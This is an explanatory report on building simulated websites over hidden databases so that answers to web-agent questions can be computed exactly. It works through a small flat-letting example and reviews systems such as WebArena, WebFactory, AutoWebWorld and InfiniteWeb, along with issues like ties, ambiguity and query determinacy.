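# Simulated websites with hidden databases as a source of checkable questions for web agents

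## What is a simulated website with a hidden database, and what problem does it solve?

A web agent is an AI system that operates a browser to reach a goal someone has set in ordinary language, such as finding the cheapest flat in a city or posting a question to a forum. A simulated website is a site that a tester builds for such agents and runs privately, with no real customers. Its pages draw their content from a hidden database of structured records, which the agent may read only as the pages display them. The records are often stored in SQL tables or in a file in JSON, a plain-text format made of named fields and lists. Because the tester owns the records, a short program can compute the correct answer to a question about the site, so no person has to look it up. Researchers use such sites to test and train agents.

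An agent repeatedly receives some version of the current page, returns one action, and receives the resulting page. *WebArena*, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, presents a widely used set of simulated websites with a typical setup. The agent gets the page's address, the open tabs and the page itself. The tester can supply the page as a screenshot, as HTML (the page's source code) or as an accessibility tree, a compact outline that gives each useful element's role, text and properties. The agent can click, hover, type, press keys, switch tabs, go back or jump to an address. In the outline, a shop's "Add to Cart" button might have the number 1582, and the agent presses it with a command to click 1582. At the end, the agent stops and gives an answer if the task calls for one.

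### Why success is hard to check on the live web

One problem with testing web agents on live public websites is that the sites change. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 random tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of crowdsourced tasks for real websites, and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated reference solution. Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 sites, and the team has promised to swap out tasks that expire, which means permanent upkeep. A tester can instead ask only about facts that never change, but this rules out questions about prices, stock, timetables and other current information, which is much of what people go online for.

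Many live sites also use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs, to block agents. Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong protection of this kind, so their scores cover only sites that let an agent in. An agent's actions on a live site have real effects. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, warn that an agent exploring by trial and error may interfere with other users or break a platform's rules. A live site is also hard to reset for a second try.

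The worst difficulty for grading, though, is that the tester does not have the correct answer. *AutoWebWorld* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a click on "Add to cart". The page may change visibly, but an outsider cannot check directly whether the cart now holds the right item, in the right quantity, with the right discount, because those facts are stored in the shop's own systems. A question about the cheapest of several hundred listings raises the same problem. The company could answer it with one query, but the tester has to go through the same pages as the agent and may also make mistakes.

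### Where a verdict can come from

People can grade each run, as Xue and colleagues did for six agents. At least two annotators read the task, the list of actions and the screenshots, and a third settled any conflict. With 300 tasks per agent, the comparison required at least 3,600 human judgments, and people would have to grade any new agent's runs too.

People also disagree about whether an agent has succeeded. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had contractors label 106 runs on live websites. Agreement between annotators was between 0.53 and 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguous questions. For example, if someone asks where a conference is taking place, and it has a main venue and a secondary one in another country, it is unclear whether an answer that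 names only the main venue is correct. Some of it comes from oversight. When the annotators saw an automatic judge's reasoning, they changed about 17% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, because the judge had found an error they had missed.

A cheaper option is a model judge, a language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent succeeded. Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents*, used one because their system, InSTA, sent agents to 150,000 live sites, too many for human graders. To measure the judge's accuracy, they ran agents on tasks from 100 sites and labelled the runs by hand. Each candidate model read the task, the actions and the text of the final page, and estimated the probability of success; anything above one half counted as a pass. GPT-4o matched the human label most often, at 82.6%,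 but was still wrong on about one run in six. Llama 3.1 70B matched it 81.7% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 78.0%. Llama's accuracy rose to 93.1% on the verdicts it gave with full confidence, but about 13% of the runs it passed with full confidence had failed.

Later figures fall in the same range. Xue and colleagues report about 85% for their own judge, WebJudge, and *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports agreement in 43 of 50 cases. The most careful measurement from 2026 comes from Rosset and colleagues, whose Universal Verifier first lists criteria for the task and then looks for the screenshots relevant to each one. It matched human verdicts on 81% of one set of 140 runs and on 88% of the 106 runs above. The tasks and agents differ from InSTA's, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The Universal Verifier was clearly better at catching failures. It passed only 1%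 and 8% of the runs that people had failed, while two older judges, in their original versions, passed between 22% and 60%. In exchange, it rejected almost a third of the runs that people had passed.

When most runs fail, agreement rates like these can make a judge look more accurate than it is. Rosset and colleagues' published error rates imply that only about 17% of the 106 runs succeeded, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored about 83%. Out of 100 such runs, the Universal Verifier would pass about 12 successful runs and 7 failed ones, while WebJudge would pass about 15 successful runs and 33 failed ones. This difference matters a lot in training, where developers often teach the next agent to imitate the runs that pass.

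The remaining option is for the tester to own the data, so that nobody has to infer the site's state from screenshots. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on desktop software rather than websites. It found that programs that read an application's internal state agreed with human graders more closely than a model judge did, especially where success depended on details that a screenshot does not show. A question about a simulated website gives the tester a further advantage, because the correct answer can exist before the agent starts. Automatic checks can still be wrong, and human reviewers judged those of Chae and colleagues correct in only 76% of cases. But a tester can rerun and repair a faulty program, which is harder to do with a model's opinion.

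### The parts of the method, and one question followed through them

The method has five parts: the records, the pages that display them, a question, an answer key (the correct answer, computed from the records and stored) and a checker, the program that compares the agent's reply with the key. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) gives a similar but more formal list, with page templates, links and menus, database records, and task instructions with conditions for completion. It also includes a map from the variables on each page to fields in the database. Without a correct map, the price on the screen could differ from the price in the key.

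Chae and colleagues, for example, had a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, build a copy of an apartment-rental site. Its database holds listings, each with an identifier, a name and a minimum monthly price, and its pages let a visitor search by city and sort the results. In one task, a web agent must sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio by price, lowest first, and report the name and minimum price of the first one. A program of a few lines produces the answer key by requesting the Columbus listings in the same order and returning the name and price of the first, which is Reed-Hill Apartments. The checker then tests whether the agent's reply includes that name. The agent has no access to the database, the program or the checker, so it has to find the search box, enter the city, choose the right sort order and read the top entry. If it forgets to sort, it will probably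 name another building and fail. Changing the city in the program creates a new question and answer with almost no extra work. In all, Chae and colleagues generated 7,400 tasks across 149 simulated sites without manual annotation.

This approach does not require web pages. *RIKER*, a system for testing how well AI retrieves facts from documents, uses generated leases. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes how a database of landlords, tenants, dates and rents serves as the answer key. A query can then return, for example, the total monthly rent on all of one landlord's leases. On a website, an agent must also use search boxes, filters and links to reach the facts.

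The apartment question is an information question, which the agent completes by stating a fact. An action task ends with a change to the site's data, such as a booking or a deleted review. Zhou and colleagues include both kinds. "When was the last time I bought shampoo" sends the agent through a customer's order history and needs a date in reply, whereas a request to delete a certain user's reviews needs no reply, so the checker has to inspect the site afterwards. Reading normally leaves the records unchanged, so the same answer key works for every run, but an action task alters them, and the tester must restore the site before the next attempt. An action can also have side effects that nobody thought to check for. From here on, this report mainly covers information questions and discusses action tasks where the evidence on them is relevant to the same point.

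### From bAbI to WebArena

Researchers were computing answers from invented worlds before there were web agents based on language models. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI, twenty sets of simple reading exercises. A small simulation moves characters and objects between places, under rules such as that nobody can pick up what someone else is holding, and an automated grammar turns the events into sentences. For example, Joe goes to the playground, Bob goes to the office, and Joe gets the football. Where is the football? The program that ran the simulation can compute the answer because it has the state of the world in memory. People wrote the rules and the vocabulary, but not the individual questions or their answers. The worlds were tiny, typically with four characters, six places and three objects, and the reader was given the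 whole story.

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) did the same for pictures and made the link between question and answer explicit. Each of its 100,000 images is generated from a list of three to ten geometric objects with known shapes, sizes, colours, materials and positions. Each question is also a small program. For "How many red things are there?", the program selects the red objects on the list and counts them to get the answer. The generator discarded questions without a unique answer, such as one about "the cube" to the right of the sphere when two cubes are there. The wording still came from people, through handwritten templates and crowdworkers' rewrites. Johnson and colleagues cautioned that a system made to fit the CLEVR world might score well on it and fail on real images, so they wanted it used alongside other tests. The same caution applies to everything built this way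 since.

*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) moved to the web with MiniWoB, a collection of small practice pages for agents that use a mouse and keyboard. For more realistic tasks, crowdworkers wrote questions and demonstrated how to answer them on real sites, while the researchers stored the traffic so that an approximate copy of each site would work offline. These copies stayed the same when the real sites changed, but they did not include the databases behind the pages, and the questions and answers still came from people.

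*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated shop of realistic size, with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. Each product has attributes hidden from the agent, which a program uses to score the agent's purchase. For example, an instruction might ask for a black-and-blue sneaker that is waterproof, has a soft sole and costs under 90 dollars. These are four requirements (two attributes, a colour option and the price), so an agent that buys a pair meeting all but the soft sole gets three quarters of the reward. The program also lowers the score if the product is of the wrong type altogether. Although the scoring is automatic, people wrote the 12,087 instructions, each after looking at a target product, and the researchers sorted through the candidate attributes by hand.

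WebArena followed in 2023 with much fuller sites: a shop, a discussion forum, a platform for software projects and a system for managing an online store, all self-hosted and filled with data sampled from real sites. Zhou and colleagues therefore had the data needed to compute many of the answers, but they wrote the 812 tasks themselves, with some suggestions from ChatGPT. For the information questions, two people worked out each reference answer, and a third decided when they differed. In the apartment example from 2026, by contrast, a language model writes both the question and the program that answers it.

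## How is an exact answer computed from the data?

Whether a person or a language model writes the program that answers a question, the program does the same thing. It goes through the records, keeps those that meet the question's conditions, and returns a field or a total. A flat-letting site with six records is enough to show the steps. Each record gives the flat's name, its district, the number of bedrooms, whether pets may live there, the monthly rent and the letting agent. (A letting agent is the firm that rents the flat out for its owner, and has nothing to do with web agents.) In JSON the hidden database looks like this:

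```json
[
  {"name": "Quay 4", "district": "North", "bedrooms": 2, "pets": "yes", "rent": 1180, "agent": "Vale"},
  {"name": "Mill 9", "district": "North", "bedrooms": 2, "pets": "no",  "rent": 1050, "agent": "Reed"},
  {"name": "Pier 2", "district": "South", "bedrooms": 2, "pets": "yes", "rent": 990,  "agent": "Vale"},
  {"name": "Dock 7", "district": "North", "bedrooms": 2, "pets": "yes", "rent": 1120, "agent": "Foss"},
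  {"name": "Rope 3", "district": "South", "bedrooms": 3, "pets": "yes", "rent": 1090, "agent": "Reed"},
  {"name": "Kiln 5", "district": "North", "bedrooms": 1, "pets": "yes", "rent": 900,  "agent": "Reed"}
]
```

Suppose the question is "Who lets the cheapest two-bedroom flat in North that allows pets?" If the tester loads the records into an SQL table called flats, the query is:

```sql
SELECT agent
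FROM flats
WHERE district = 'North' AND bedrooms = 2 AND pets = 'yes'
ORDER BY rent
LIMIT 1;
```

Four flats are in North: Quay 4, Mill 9, Dock 7 and Kiln 5. The query excludes Kiln 5 because it has only one bedroom, and Mill 9 because it does not allow pets. The ORDER BY line sorts the remaining two by rent, lowest first, and LIMIT 1 keeps only the top row, which is Dock 7 at 1120. The SELECT line returns that flat's letting agent, Foss, which the tester stores as the answer key. A person could find this answer by eye among six records, but the same five-line query would also work on six thousand.

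### Working out what went wrong

In this example, a web agent that overlooks any one part of the question picks the wrong flat, one that Foss does not let.

| Part of the question ignored | Flat the agent finds | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Dock 7 | Foss |
| Allows pets | Mill 9 | Reed |
| In North | Pier 2 | Vale |
| Two bedrooms | Kiln 5 | Reed |
| Cheapest (takes the first match listed) | Quay 4 | Vale |

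A wrong reply therefore gives the tester a clue about the mistake. If the agent replies "Vale", it probably searched both districts or took the first suitable flat without comparing rents. If it replies "Reed", it probably missed the pet rule or the number of bedrooms. If the question also asked for the flat's name, each of these four mistakes would produce a different reply. The agent might also have misread a page or made up a name, so the tester should check the clue against the log of the agent's clicks.

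Many questions about the same data are much less useful. The answer to "Who lets the cheapest one-bedroom flat in North that allows pets?" is Reed, who lets Kiln 5. But Kiln 5 is also the cheapest flat on the whole site, so an agent that ignores the district, bedrooms and pets and just sorts by rent will also answer "Reed". The question looks as hard as the one about Dock 7 but tests very little. A generator can catch this by removing each condition from the query in turn, running the shortened query, and keeping the question only if the answer changes every time.

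This test also guards against errors in the query itself. *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* (Pourreza and Rafiei, 2023) reports such errors in the question sets used to test text-to-SQL systems, which translate ordinary questions into queries. Some of the reference queries left out a condition from the question, such as that a pet must be a dog, on the mistaken assumption that every row met it. A query like this can return the right answer until someone changes the data. A tester who refills a site with new records would then get wrong answer keys and no error message.

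### Types of question and what they demand

The six records support most of the common question types. For the join, suppose the site also has a page for each letting agent that lists the office's closing time: 17:00 for Vale, 18:00 for Reed and 16:30 for Foss.

| Type | Example | Answer | What the query does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | What is the rent of Rope 3? | 1090 | Finds one record and returns one field |
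| Filter | Which flats in North allow pets? | Quay 4, Dock 7, Kiln 5 | Returns every matching record |
| Superlative | Who lets the cheapest two-bedroom flat in North that allows pets? | Foss | Filters, sorts and takes the top record |
| Count | How many flats in North allow pets? | 3 | Counts the matching records |
| Sum | What is the total monthly rent of Reed's flats? | 3040 | Adds up a field |
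| Join | When does the office that lets Dock 7 close? | 16:30 | Matches records in two tables |

For a lookup question, the agent has to find the right page and read one value. A filter question requires the complete list, so the agent must notice when there is another page of results. A superlative question has a short answer, but the agent has to compare every competing flat, since it can't know that Dock 7 is the cheapest without ruling out Quay 4.

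A count also depends on every record, but errors can cancel out. An agent that wrongly includes Mill 9 and misses Kiln 5 still replies "3". A sum is harder to get right by accident. If the agent misses Kiln 5, its total for Reed is 2140, and the missing flat can be identified from the shortfall of 900. In a join, the agent carries a result from one page to another, so an early mistake affects everything after it. If it confuses Dock 7 with Mill 9, it will read the closing time correctly but from the wrong office's page.

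The query alone does not show how much work a question takes, because the site's controls may do part of it. The Columbus question from Chae and colleagues is a superlative over every listing in the city, but the agent only has to click the sort button and read the top entry. If a results page prints "3 flats found", the agent can read the count instead of working it out. In another sample task from Chae and colleagues, for example, the agent filters a pet-adoption site to cats and reports the number of results.

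RIKER, the benchmark based on generated leases, compares the difficulty of the types, although its models read documents and don't browse. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, templates turn the database's records into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations, and no language model writes any of the text.

The names in all three kinds of document come from shared pools, so the sales agent on a lease is the same person in the field report and the staff evaluation. If a program generated each document independently, the same department might have a different manager in every evaluation. There would then be no sensible answer to a question such as which manager wrote the most evaluations in a given quarter.

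RIKER's questions span twelve levels, from reading a stated rent to working out how many leases were active in a given quarter. With 110 documents in its input, the model Qwen3-Next-80B correctly answered 91.4% of single-document questions and 92.6% of those that combined several documents. With 369 documents the scores were 94.0% and 80.8%, and with 637 they were 88.8% and 59.6%. So for this model, counting and adding were no harder than looking things up at 110 documents, but they became much harder as the number of documents grew. Weaker models already had a large gap between the two kinds of question at 110 documents. These models are from 2025, and newer ones probably score higher.

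RIKER also includes questions that the documents can't answer, such as the rent on a lease held by someone who does not exist. A similar question for the flat-letting site is "What is the rent of Quay 9?" The query returns no rows, so the tester stores "unknown" as the key. In the 369-document test, models made up answers to such questions at rates ranging from 7.9% for GLM-4.5 to 96.3% for Granite-4-Tiny.

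Because the answer keys come from the database, a tester can produce a new set of documents and questions by changing the random seed. In a test of four models on four such sets, accuracy for the best of them varied by less than 2% and the ranking stayed the same, so the particular names and numbers seem to matter little.

### One answer and one reading

The question must have only one reasonable reading and exactly one correct answer, with no ties. The agent must also be able to work out that answer from the pages. A query can run without an error even when the question doesn't meet these requirements.

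Ties are easy to overlook. Suppose that Vale lowers the rent of Quay 4 to 1120, the same as Dock 7. Both "Vale" and "Foss" are now correct, but LIMIT 1 still returns only one row, and SQL does not guarantee which one. About half of the agents that read the site correctly might then fail. Pourreza and Rafiei found that in each of Spider and BIRD, two widely used text-to-SQL collections, 16% of the development questions have reference queries with LIMIT 1 that could have this problem. Including other causes of arbitrary choice raises the share to 23% for Spider and 21% for BIRD. Not all of these queries have a tie in the current data.

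Generated data can easily contain ties, because a language model tends to fill a field with a few plausible values. Wu and colleagues print an example data file from one of their simulated sites, a health portal with 20 doctors. Five of the doctors share the top rating of 4.9, so a question about the highest-rated doctor would have five correct answers.

To avoid this, the query can first find the lowest rent among the suitable flats, then return every letting agent with a suitable flat at that rent. Pourreza and Rafiei rewrote the benchmark queries in much the same way. If the result has more than one name, the generator discards the question or accepts all the names. The check should count different agents rather than flats, because if Reed lets both of the cheapest flats, the answer is still Reed.

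Unclear wording is harder to detect, because the query runs and returns a plausible number. For example, "What is the average rent per bedroom in North?" has two reasonable readings. Averaging the four flats' rents per bedroom (590, 525, 560 and 900) gives about 644, while dividing the total rent of 4250 by the seven bedrooms gives about 607. An agent that chooses the reading the tester did not intend will fail.

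In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) studied choices of this kind, including how to treat ties and whether to count rows or distinct things. The answers to 156 of BIRD's development questions, one in ten, change under another interpretation. They tested four models on 79 of these questions where both interpretations were valid. Accepting either answer raised the models' accuracy from 25% to 57%. On questions like these, scoring against a single stored answer mostly measures whether the model makes the same choice as the person who wrote the query.

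One remedy is for people to solve the questions independently. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) presents a benchmark for agents that analyse data. Two of its authors reviewed every dataset and worked out every answer. When they disagreed about a question or its data, the cause was almost always ambiguous wording, so they clarified the question and gave each new version to another author until the intended answer was clear. This is thorough, but it brings back much of the manual work that computed answers are supposed to save.

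Automatic checks of wording take less work than human review but miss more problems. Xu and colleagues generated sets of three related requests, in which two each spelled out one interpretation and the third left the choice open. Code and two language models checked every set. Two of the researchers then reviewed the 307 sets that had passed and rejected about a quarter, leaving 232. These requests involved fine distinctions in calculation, so automatic checks would probably miss fewer problems in requests for a simple lookup.

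### Can the agent recover the answer from the pages?

Because the agent sees only the pages, a question is fair only if they contain enough information to settle it.

To state this exactly, let D be a database, P(D) everything an agent could see on the site when D fills its pages, and q(D) the answer that the query returns. P(D) includes the results of every search, filter and sort order that the site offers. The answer is recoverable if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that the site could hold,

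P(D₁) = P(D₂) implies q(D₁) = q(D₂).

If two databases produce the same observable pages, the query must return the same answer on both. Otherwise the agent can only guess the answer, because it cannot tell which database produced the pages.

The condition fails if the query uses a field that the site does not display. Suppose that no page mentions pets and there is no filter for them. Let D₁ be the six records, and let D₂ be the same except that Dock 7 does not allow pets. Both databases produce identical pages, but the query returns Foss on D₁ and Vale on D₂, where Quay 4 is the only two-bedroom flat in North that allows pets. An agent that sees only these pages therefore cannot be sure which answer is right.

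Rounding can have the same effect. Suppose the site rounds rents down to the nearest hundred, so that both Quay 4 and Dock 7 appear as "from 1100". If the two flats swapped rents, the pages would stay the same, but the answer would change from Foss to Vale. Whether rounding matters depends on the question. If the site rounded to the nearest hundred instead, Quay 4 would appear as 1200 and Dock 7 as 1100, so the agent could still see which was cheaper, but it couldn't work out the exact total of Reed's rents.

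The site's controls can also reveal information that the display hides. If a sort button uses the exact rents, Dock 7 will come before Quay 4 in the results even though both are listed as "from 1100". Swapping their rents would then change the results page, and an agent that sorts by rent can find the right flat. A working pet filter would likewise make up for the missing pet field. A results list that stops after a fixed number of entries can hide information, because a cheaper flat might be just below the cut-off.

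Database theorists call this condition query determinacy, and they call the visible results "views". *Datalog Rewritings of Regular Path Queries using Views* (2015) expresses the condition as the existence of a function f such that q(D) = f(P(D)) for every database D, which means the answer q(D) depends only on the views P(D). Even when f exists, it may be hard to compute. An answer can be recoverable in principle but still require an agent to open a hundred thousand pages.

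Ideally, a generator would test every question for determinacy, but no algorithm can do this correctly for every set of views and every query. In *The Hunt for a Red Spider*, Gogacz and Marcinkowski (2015) proved the problem undecidable even when the views and the query are all conjunctive queries, which can combine tables and require fields to match but cannot count or rank. Their proof allowed infinite databases, and they extended it to finite ones in 2016.

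Some restricted cases are decidable. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *A Decidable Case of Query Determinacy*, cover views that each select rows from a single table and show some of the columns, such as a results page listing the names and rents of flats in North. The query may filter and join tables, as long as it does not join a table to itself and its conditions are simple enough. A standard logic solver can then decide whether the views determine the query's answer. Zhang and colleagues were working on access control for web applications, which aims to let a user run only those queries whose answers the permitted views already determine. They note that real views often contain joins, which their result does not cover. It also does not cover superlatives, counts or sums.

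In practice a tester can avoid most of this by checking that the agent can reach every record, can tell when it has seen them all, and sees the exact value of each field the query uses. The agent could then copy the relevant table from the pages and run the query itself, which would give it the answer to any type of question. These conditions are stricter than necessary, as the sort button shows, but they are easy to check.

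A tester also usually has one particular database and only needs to know whether its pages determine the answer. Gogacz and Marcinkowski remark that this narrower problem is decidable for conjunctive queries. A quick way to look for failures is to change one value in the database, rebuild the pages and run the query again. If the answer changes but the pages don't, the question is unsound. A question can pass this test many times and still be unsound.

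Wu and colleagues use a simpler safeguard for some of their questions. They generate questions from the data file, then keep only those for which a model that can read images confirms that the relevant field is visible in the screenshot of the page. This works for lookups, where the answer is in one place. It would not be enough for a superlative, because the competing records must be visible too.

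### Which comes first, the query or the question?

A generator can write the query first and run it before the question is put into words. This allows an immediate check of whether there is an answer, whether there is a tie and whether each condition matters. CLEVR's questions about geometric objects were generated this way, starting from small programs. *S3Eval* (2023) does the same for tables, using SQL templates sorted by question type. One superlative template returns a text field from the row with the lowest value in some number field. On the flat-letting site, it could produce "Who lets the cheapest flat?" or "Which district has the flat with the fewest bedrooms?" Both questions have exact answers, but hardly anyone would ask the second.

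The wording of the question must also preserve the query's meaning. In SpecBridge, a system by Xu and colleagues, code builds the query from counts, sums and averages, and rejects it if the result is empty. The code then writes an exact description of everything in the query that affects the result, including filters, missing values and ties. A language model rewrites this description as a natural request, and a different model checks whether any requirements were dropped, changed or added. If the request fails this check, the system revises it once and discards it if it fails again.

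The exact description also helps find the cause of an error. If a model fails even with the exact description, it cannot do the calculation. If it succeeds with the description but fails with the natural request, the wording caused the error.

Writing the question first makes it more likely to be one a visitor would ask, but the data may not contain the answer ("Which flat is nearest a park?") or the query may not match the question. People make these mistakes too. Computer science students wrote the queries for Spider, and Pourreza and Rafiei rechecked the development questions on which two leading systems had failed. Only two-thirds of the reference queries were correct, compared with 87% of those a GPT-4-based system had written for the same questions. The error rate for Spider as a whole is lower, because a system is more likely to be marked as failing when the reference query is wrong.

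In most recent systems for web agents, a language model sees the site's data before it writes anything. For *WebFactory*, Fan, Shi and colleagues (2026) built ten simulated sites, including a shop, a hotel-booking site and an email client. Each site has a versioned data file and a machine-readable guide to its pages, the links between them and the usual routes through them. A program creates some tasks by filling templates with values from the data file, such as a maximum price of 200 dollars. A language model writes the others after reading extracts from the guide and the data.

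For an information question, such as one about a café's weekend opening hours, the system reads the answer directly from the data file and computes the route an agent would take to find it. Every task must then pass automatic checks. The fields it mentions must exist, the records must be reachable and visible with the filters in use, and a trial run along the planned route must work. An information question must also have only one answer when the system ignores differences such as capitalization and punctuation.

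Fan and colleagues measured how much the generator gains from seeing the site. They generated 80 tasks in each of four conditions: with both the guide and the data, with only the guide, with only the data, and with neither. The share of valid tasks rose from 42.3% with neither to 92.6% with both, and the share that an agent could carry out rose from 31.3% to 86.3%. With only one of the two, about 70% of tasks were valid and an agent could carry out about 60%. The share of complex tasks also rose, from 8.2% to 35.7%, so the improvement did not come from writing easier tasks.

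With 80 tasks per condition, the difference between the "neither" and "both" conditions is far too large to be chance. But the figures include action tasks as well as information questions, so they do not show how often a computed answer was right. Fan and colleagues say their method ensures that every task is executable, yet 11 of the 80 tasks could not be completed even with full access to the site.

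VeriEnv, the system of Chae and colleagues, uses a single prompt to ask a language model for 50 varied tasks for a site, each with a validation program, the program's result and a difficulty rating. The programs search and read the site's data through a Python library that the coding agent wrote along with the site. According to the project page, a task counts as valid only if its program produces a well-defined result. This rule removes questions about records or functions that do not exist, but it does not catch a program that answers a slightly different question. For example, if the model left the pet condition out of the query about North, the program would still run and return Reed.

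The Columbus program shows two further risks. It requests a single result, so if two apartment buildings shared the lowest price, it would return only one. It also relies on the library's search function to sort correctly. If the website uses the same function and it sorts prices as text, 1050 will come before 900 both on the page and in the answer key. The agent's reply will match the key, and both will be wrong. A query that reads the records directly would expose the error, because its answer would differ from what the page shows.

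The answer key is also correct only for one set of records. In Chae and colleagues' worked example, the cheapest listing in Columbus is Reed-Hill Apartments, but in their table of sample tasks, the answer to the same question is The Charles at Bexley, at $2,938 a month. They do not explain the difference, but the site's data had probably changed, since they trace most of their checkers' errors to resets that filled the database with different random values. They suggest running the validation program again to get the right key for the site's current records.

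## How are the pages built so that they agree with the database?

An answer key is only fair if the pages match the records. On the flat-letting site, the rent of Dock 7 may appear in the search results, on the flat's own page and on the page for its letting agent, Foss. If the record holds 1120, all three must show 1120, or a web agent that reads the site correctly may still be marked wrong. A filter for North must also return every flat in North and no others, and a line such as "3 flats found" must give the true count.

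The usual way to achieve this is to keep the facts out of the page's code. The code holds instructions for fetching the facts and laying them out. If the six records are loaded as a list called flats, the results page could contain:

```js
const results = flats
  .filter(flat => flat.district === chosenDistrict)
  .sort((a, b) => a.rent - b.rent);

results.forEach(flat => show(`${flat.name}: ${flat.rent} a month`));
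```

When a visitor chooses North, the code selects the four flats there, sorts them by rent and prints a line for each, starting with "Kiln 5: 900 a month". If the tester changes the record, the page changes with it. If a programmer had typed "900" directly into the page, it would be correct at first but wrong as soon as the rent changed.

Writing a whole site this way by hand takes a long time, so researchers now have language models do it. Some systems write a detailed specification and build the site from that. Others give a coding agent screenshots of a real site to copy. In both cases, code like the above fills in the finished site's pages. A more radical option is to have no site and let a language model write each page when the agent requests it.

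### AutoWebWorld: specifying every move in advance

AutoWebWorld, by Wu and colleagues, starts with a theme and the name of a real site to imitate, such as GitHub or Spotify. Before any page exists, language models write a finite state machine, which lists the states the site can be in and the permitted moves between them. A state consists of the current page and a set of variables, such as the search text, filters, sort order, page number and contents of the cart. On the flat-letting site, one state would be the results page with the district set to North, no sort order and the page number set to 1.

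Each action has preconditions, which must hold before a visitor can take it, and effects, which change the variables. Sorting by rent would set the sort order to "rent" and reset the page number to 1. Wu and colleagues require this reset for every search, filter and sort. Without it, a visitor who filters to North while on page 3 of all the flats could end up on page 3 of a one-page list.

One model proposes the state machine, a second checks it, and a third revises the parts that failed, until it passes. Among other things, the checker confirms that a visitor can reach every page that counts as success and that each action changes only the variables it should.

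A coding agent then writes the site. It begins with a style guide, a checklist, a module that runs the state machine and a data file for the site's content. It writes the pages in batches and reviews each batch. If the finished site doesn't build, the agent receives the error messages and tries again. Every button and field has the same fixed identifier in the state machine and the page code, so a program can translate "sort by rent" into a click on the correct part of the screen.

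Next, a search program works out the possible routes. It tries every permitted action from the starting state, then every permitted action from each resulting state, and so on, skipping states it has already reached. The first route it finds to any goal is therefore the shortest. Another program replays each route in a real browser and discards it if a button is missing or does not respond. A language model writes the request that a user might have made only after this check.

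This produced 11,663 working routes on 29 sites, averaging about 22 steps each. Many were close variants, and keeping one route per task left 1,215. Most of the $447 total cost went to written reasoning that accompanies each step in training. The state machines and sites cost about $109, or $3.80 per site.

Replaying a route shows that the buttons work, but not that the facts on the page are right. The state machine records that the list is sorted by rent, but not which flat should come first. If the code sorted from highest to lowest by mistake, the sort button would still respond and the route would still pass. This may not matter for a task that ends on a confirmation page, but it would mislead any agent that trusted the sort button to answer a question about the cheapest flat.

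The records can also contradict each other, even if every page copies them perfectly. The health portal's example data file has 80 records covering doctors, therapists, prescriptions, appointments, bills and insurance plans. One bill is for a "Specialist Consultation" on 10 July 2025, but the only appointment listed for that day is with Dr. David Anderson, a primary care doctor. Another is for a therapy session billed on 20 August, the day of an appointment with a pediatrician. Questions about the amount of either bill have clear answers, but the mismatch in July leaves no clear answer to "Which specialist did I see in July?"

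### InfiniteWeb: starting from the tasks

*INFINITEWEB* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite order, deriving the site from the tasks its visitors will need to do. The inputs are a screenshot of a real page from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and a short description of the kind of site, such as "online bookstore website". A language model writes eight to ten tasks for such a site. It uses the tasks to derive data models, which define each type of record and its fields, then a list of pages, and finally a set of functions that all the pages must share, such as one for adding a product to the cart.

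The shared definitions address a common problem with generated sites, which is that pages written one at a time are often incompatible. For example, two pages might expect the same data in different formats. General coding agents have this problem too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the growing amount of code the agent has to keep in its context. InfiniteWeb instead gives the model only the specifications it needs for each step.

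The next step is to generate data that make the tasks solvable. If a task asks for a product under $50, the catalogue must contain one. The catalogues are small, because the model is instructed to create only 10 to 20 records for main types such as products, and 3 to 5 for types such as brands. That many products often fit on one page, so finding the cheapest takes an agent much less work than in a real shop.

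The system then writes the site's functions and a set of tests in parallel, from the same data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give the example of a catalogue with products at $29.99 and $45.00, where the test for "under $50" checks that the search returns exactly those products. If a test fails, a model receives the expected result, the actual result and the relevant code, and tries to fix the fault. On a site selling industrial equipment, nine of ten tests passed at first, but the function for requesting a product demonstration returned nothing instead of confirming the request. After one repair, all ten tests passed. Most sites needed one to three rounds of repair, and 1.5% still had a fault after the maximum of eight.

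The actual tests may be weaker than the price example suggests. Under the published prompt, the model must never write expected values into a test and must take them from the site's own responses instead. The sample test in the prompt puts two items in a cart and checks that the total is greater than zero, so any wrong but positive total would pass. The tests also run without a browser, so they would miss a page that calls the right function but prints the wrong field. The main safeguard for the pages is an instruction not to use "any static data or hardcoded values".

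On WebGen-Bench, a benchmark of 101 websites for AI systems to build, InfiniteWeb scored 80.9% on tests of whether the sites' functions worked, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex scored 72.8% using the same underlying model. On tests of whether the pages displayed the right data, InfiniteWeb scored 94.1% and Codex 96.2%. So the shared definitions and repeated tests seem to have helped make the functions work, but not to have helped the pages display the right data.

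People also checked 100 of InfiniteWeb's tasks and found that 95 were clear and possible and had a correct automatic check. Generating a site takes about 20 minutes and costs about $1.93.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues test only the functions that the tasks need, because agents will rarely use the others. This is sensible when the tasks are fixed. But a hidden database is useful partly because testers can keep writing new questions about it, and a new question may depend on an untested filter.

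### VeriEnv: copying a real site from screenshots

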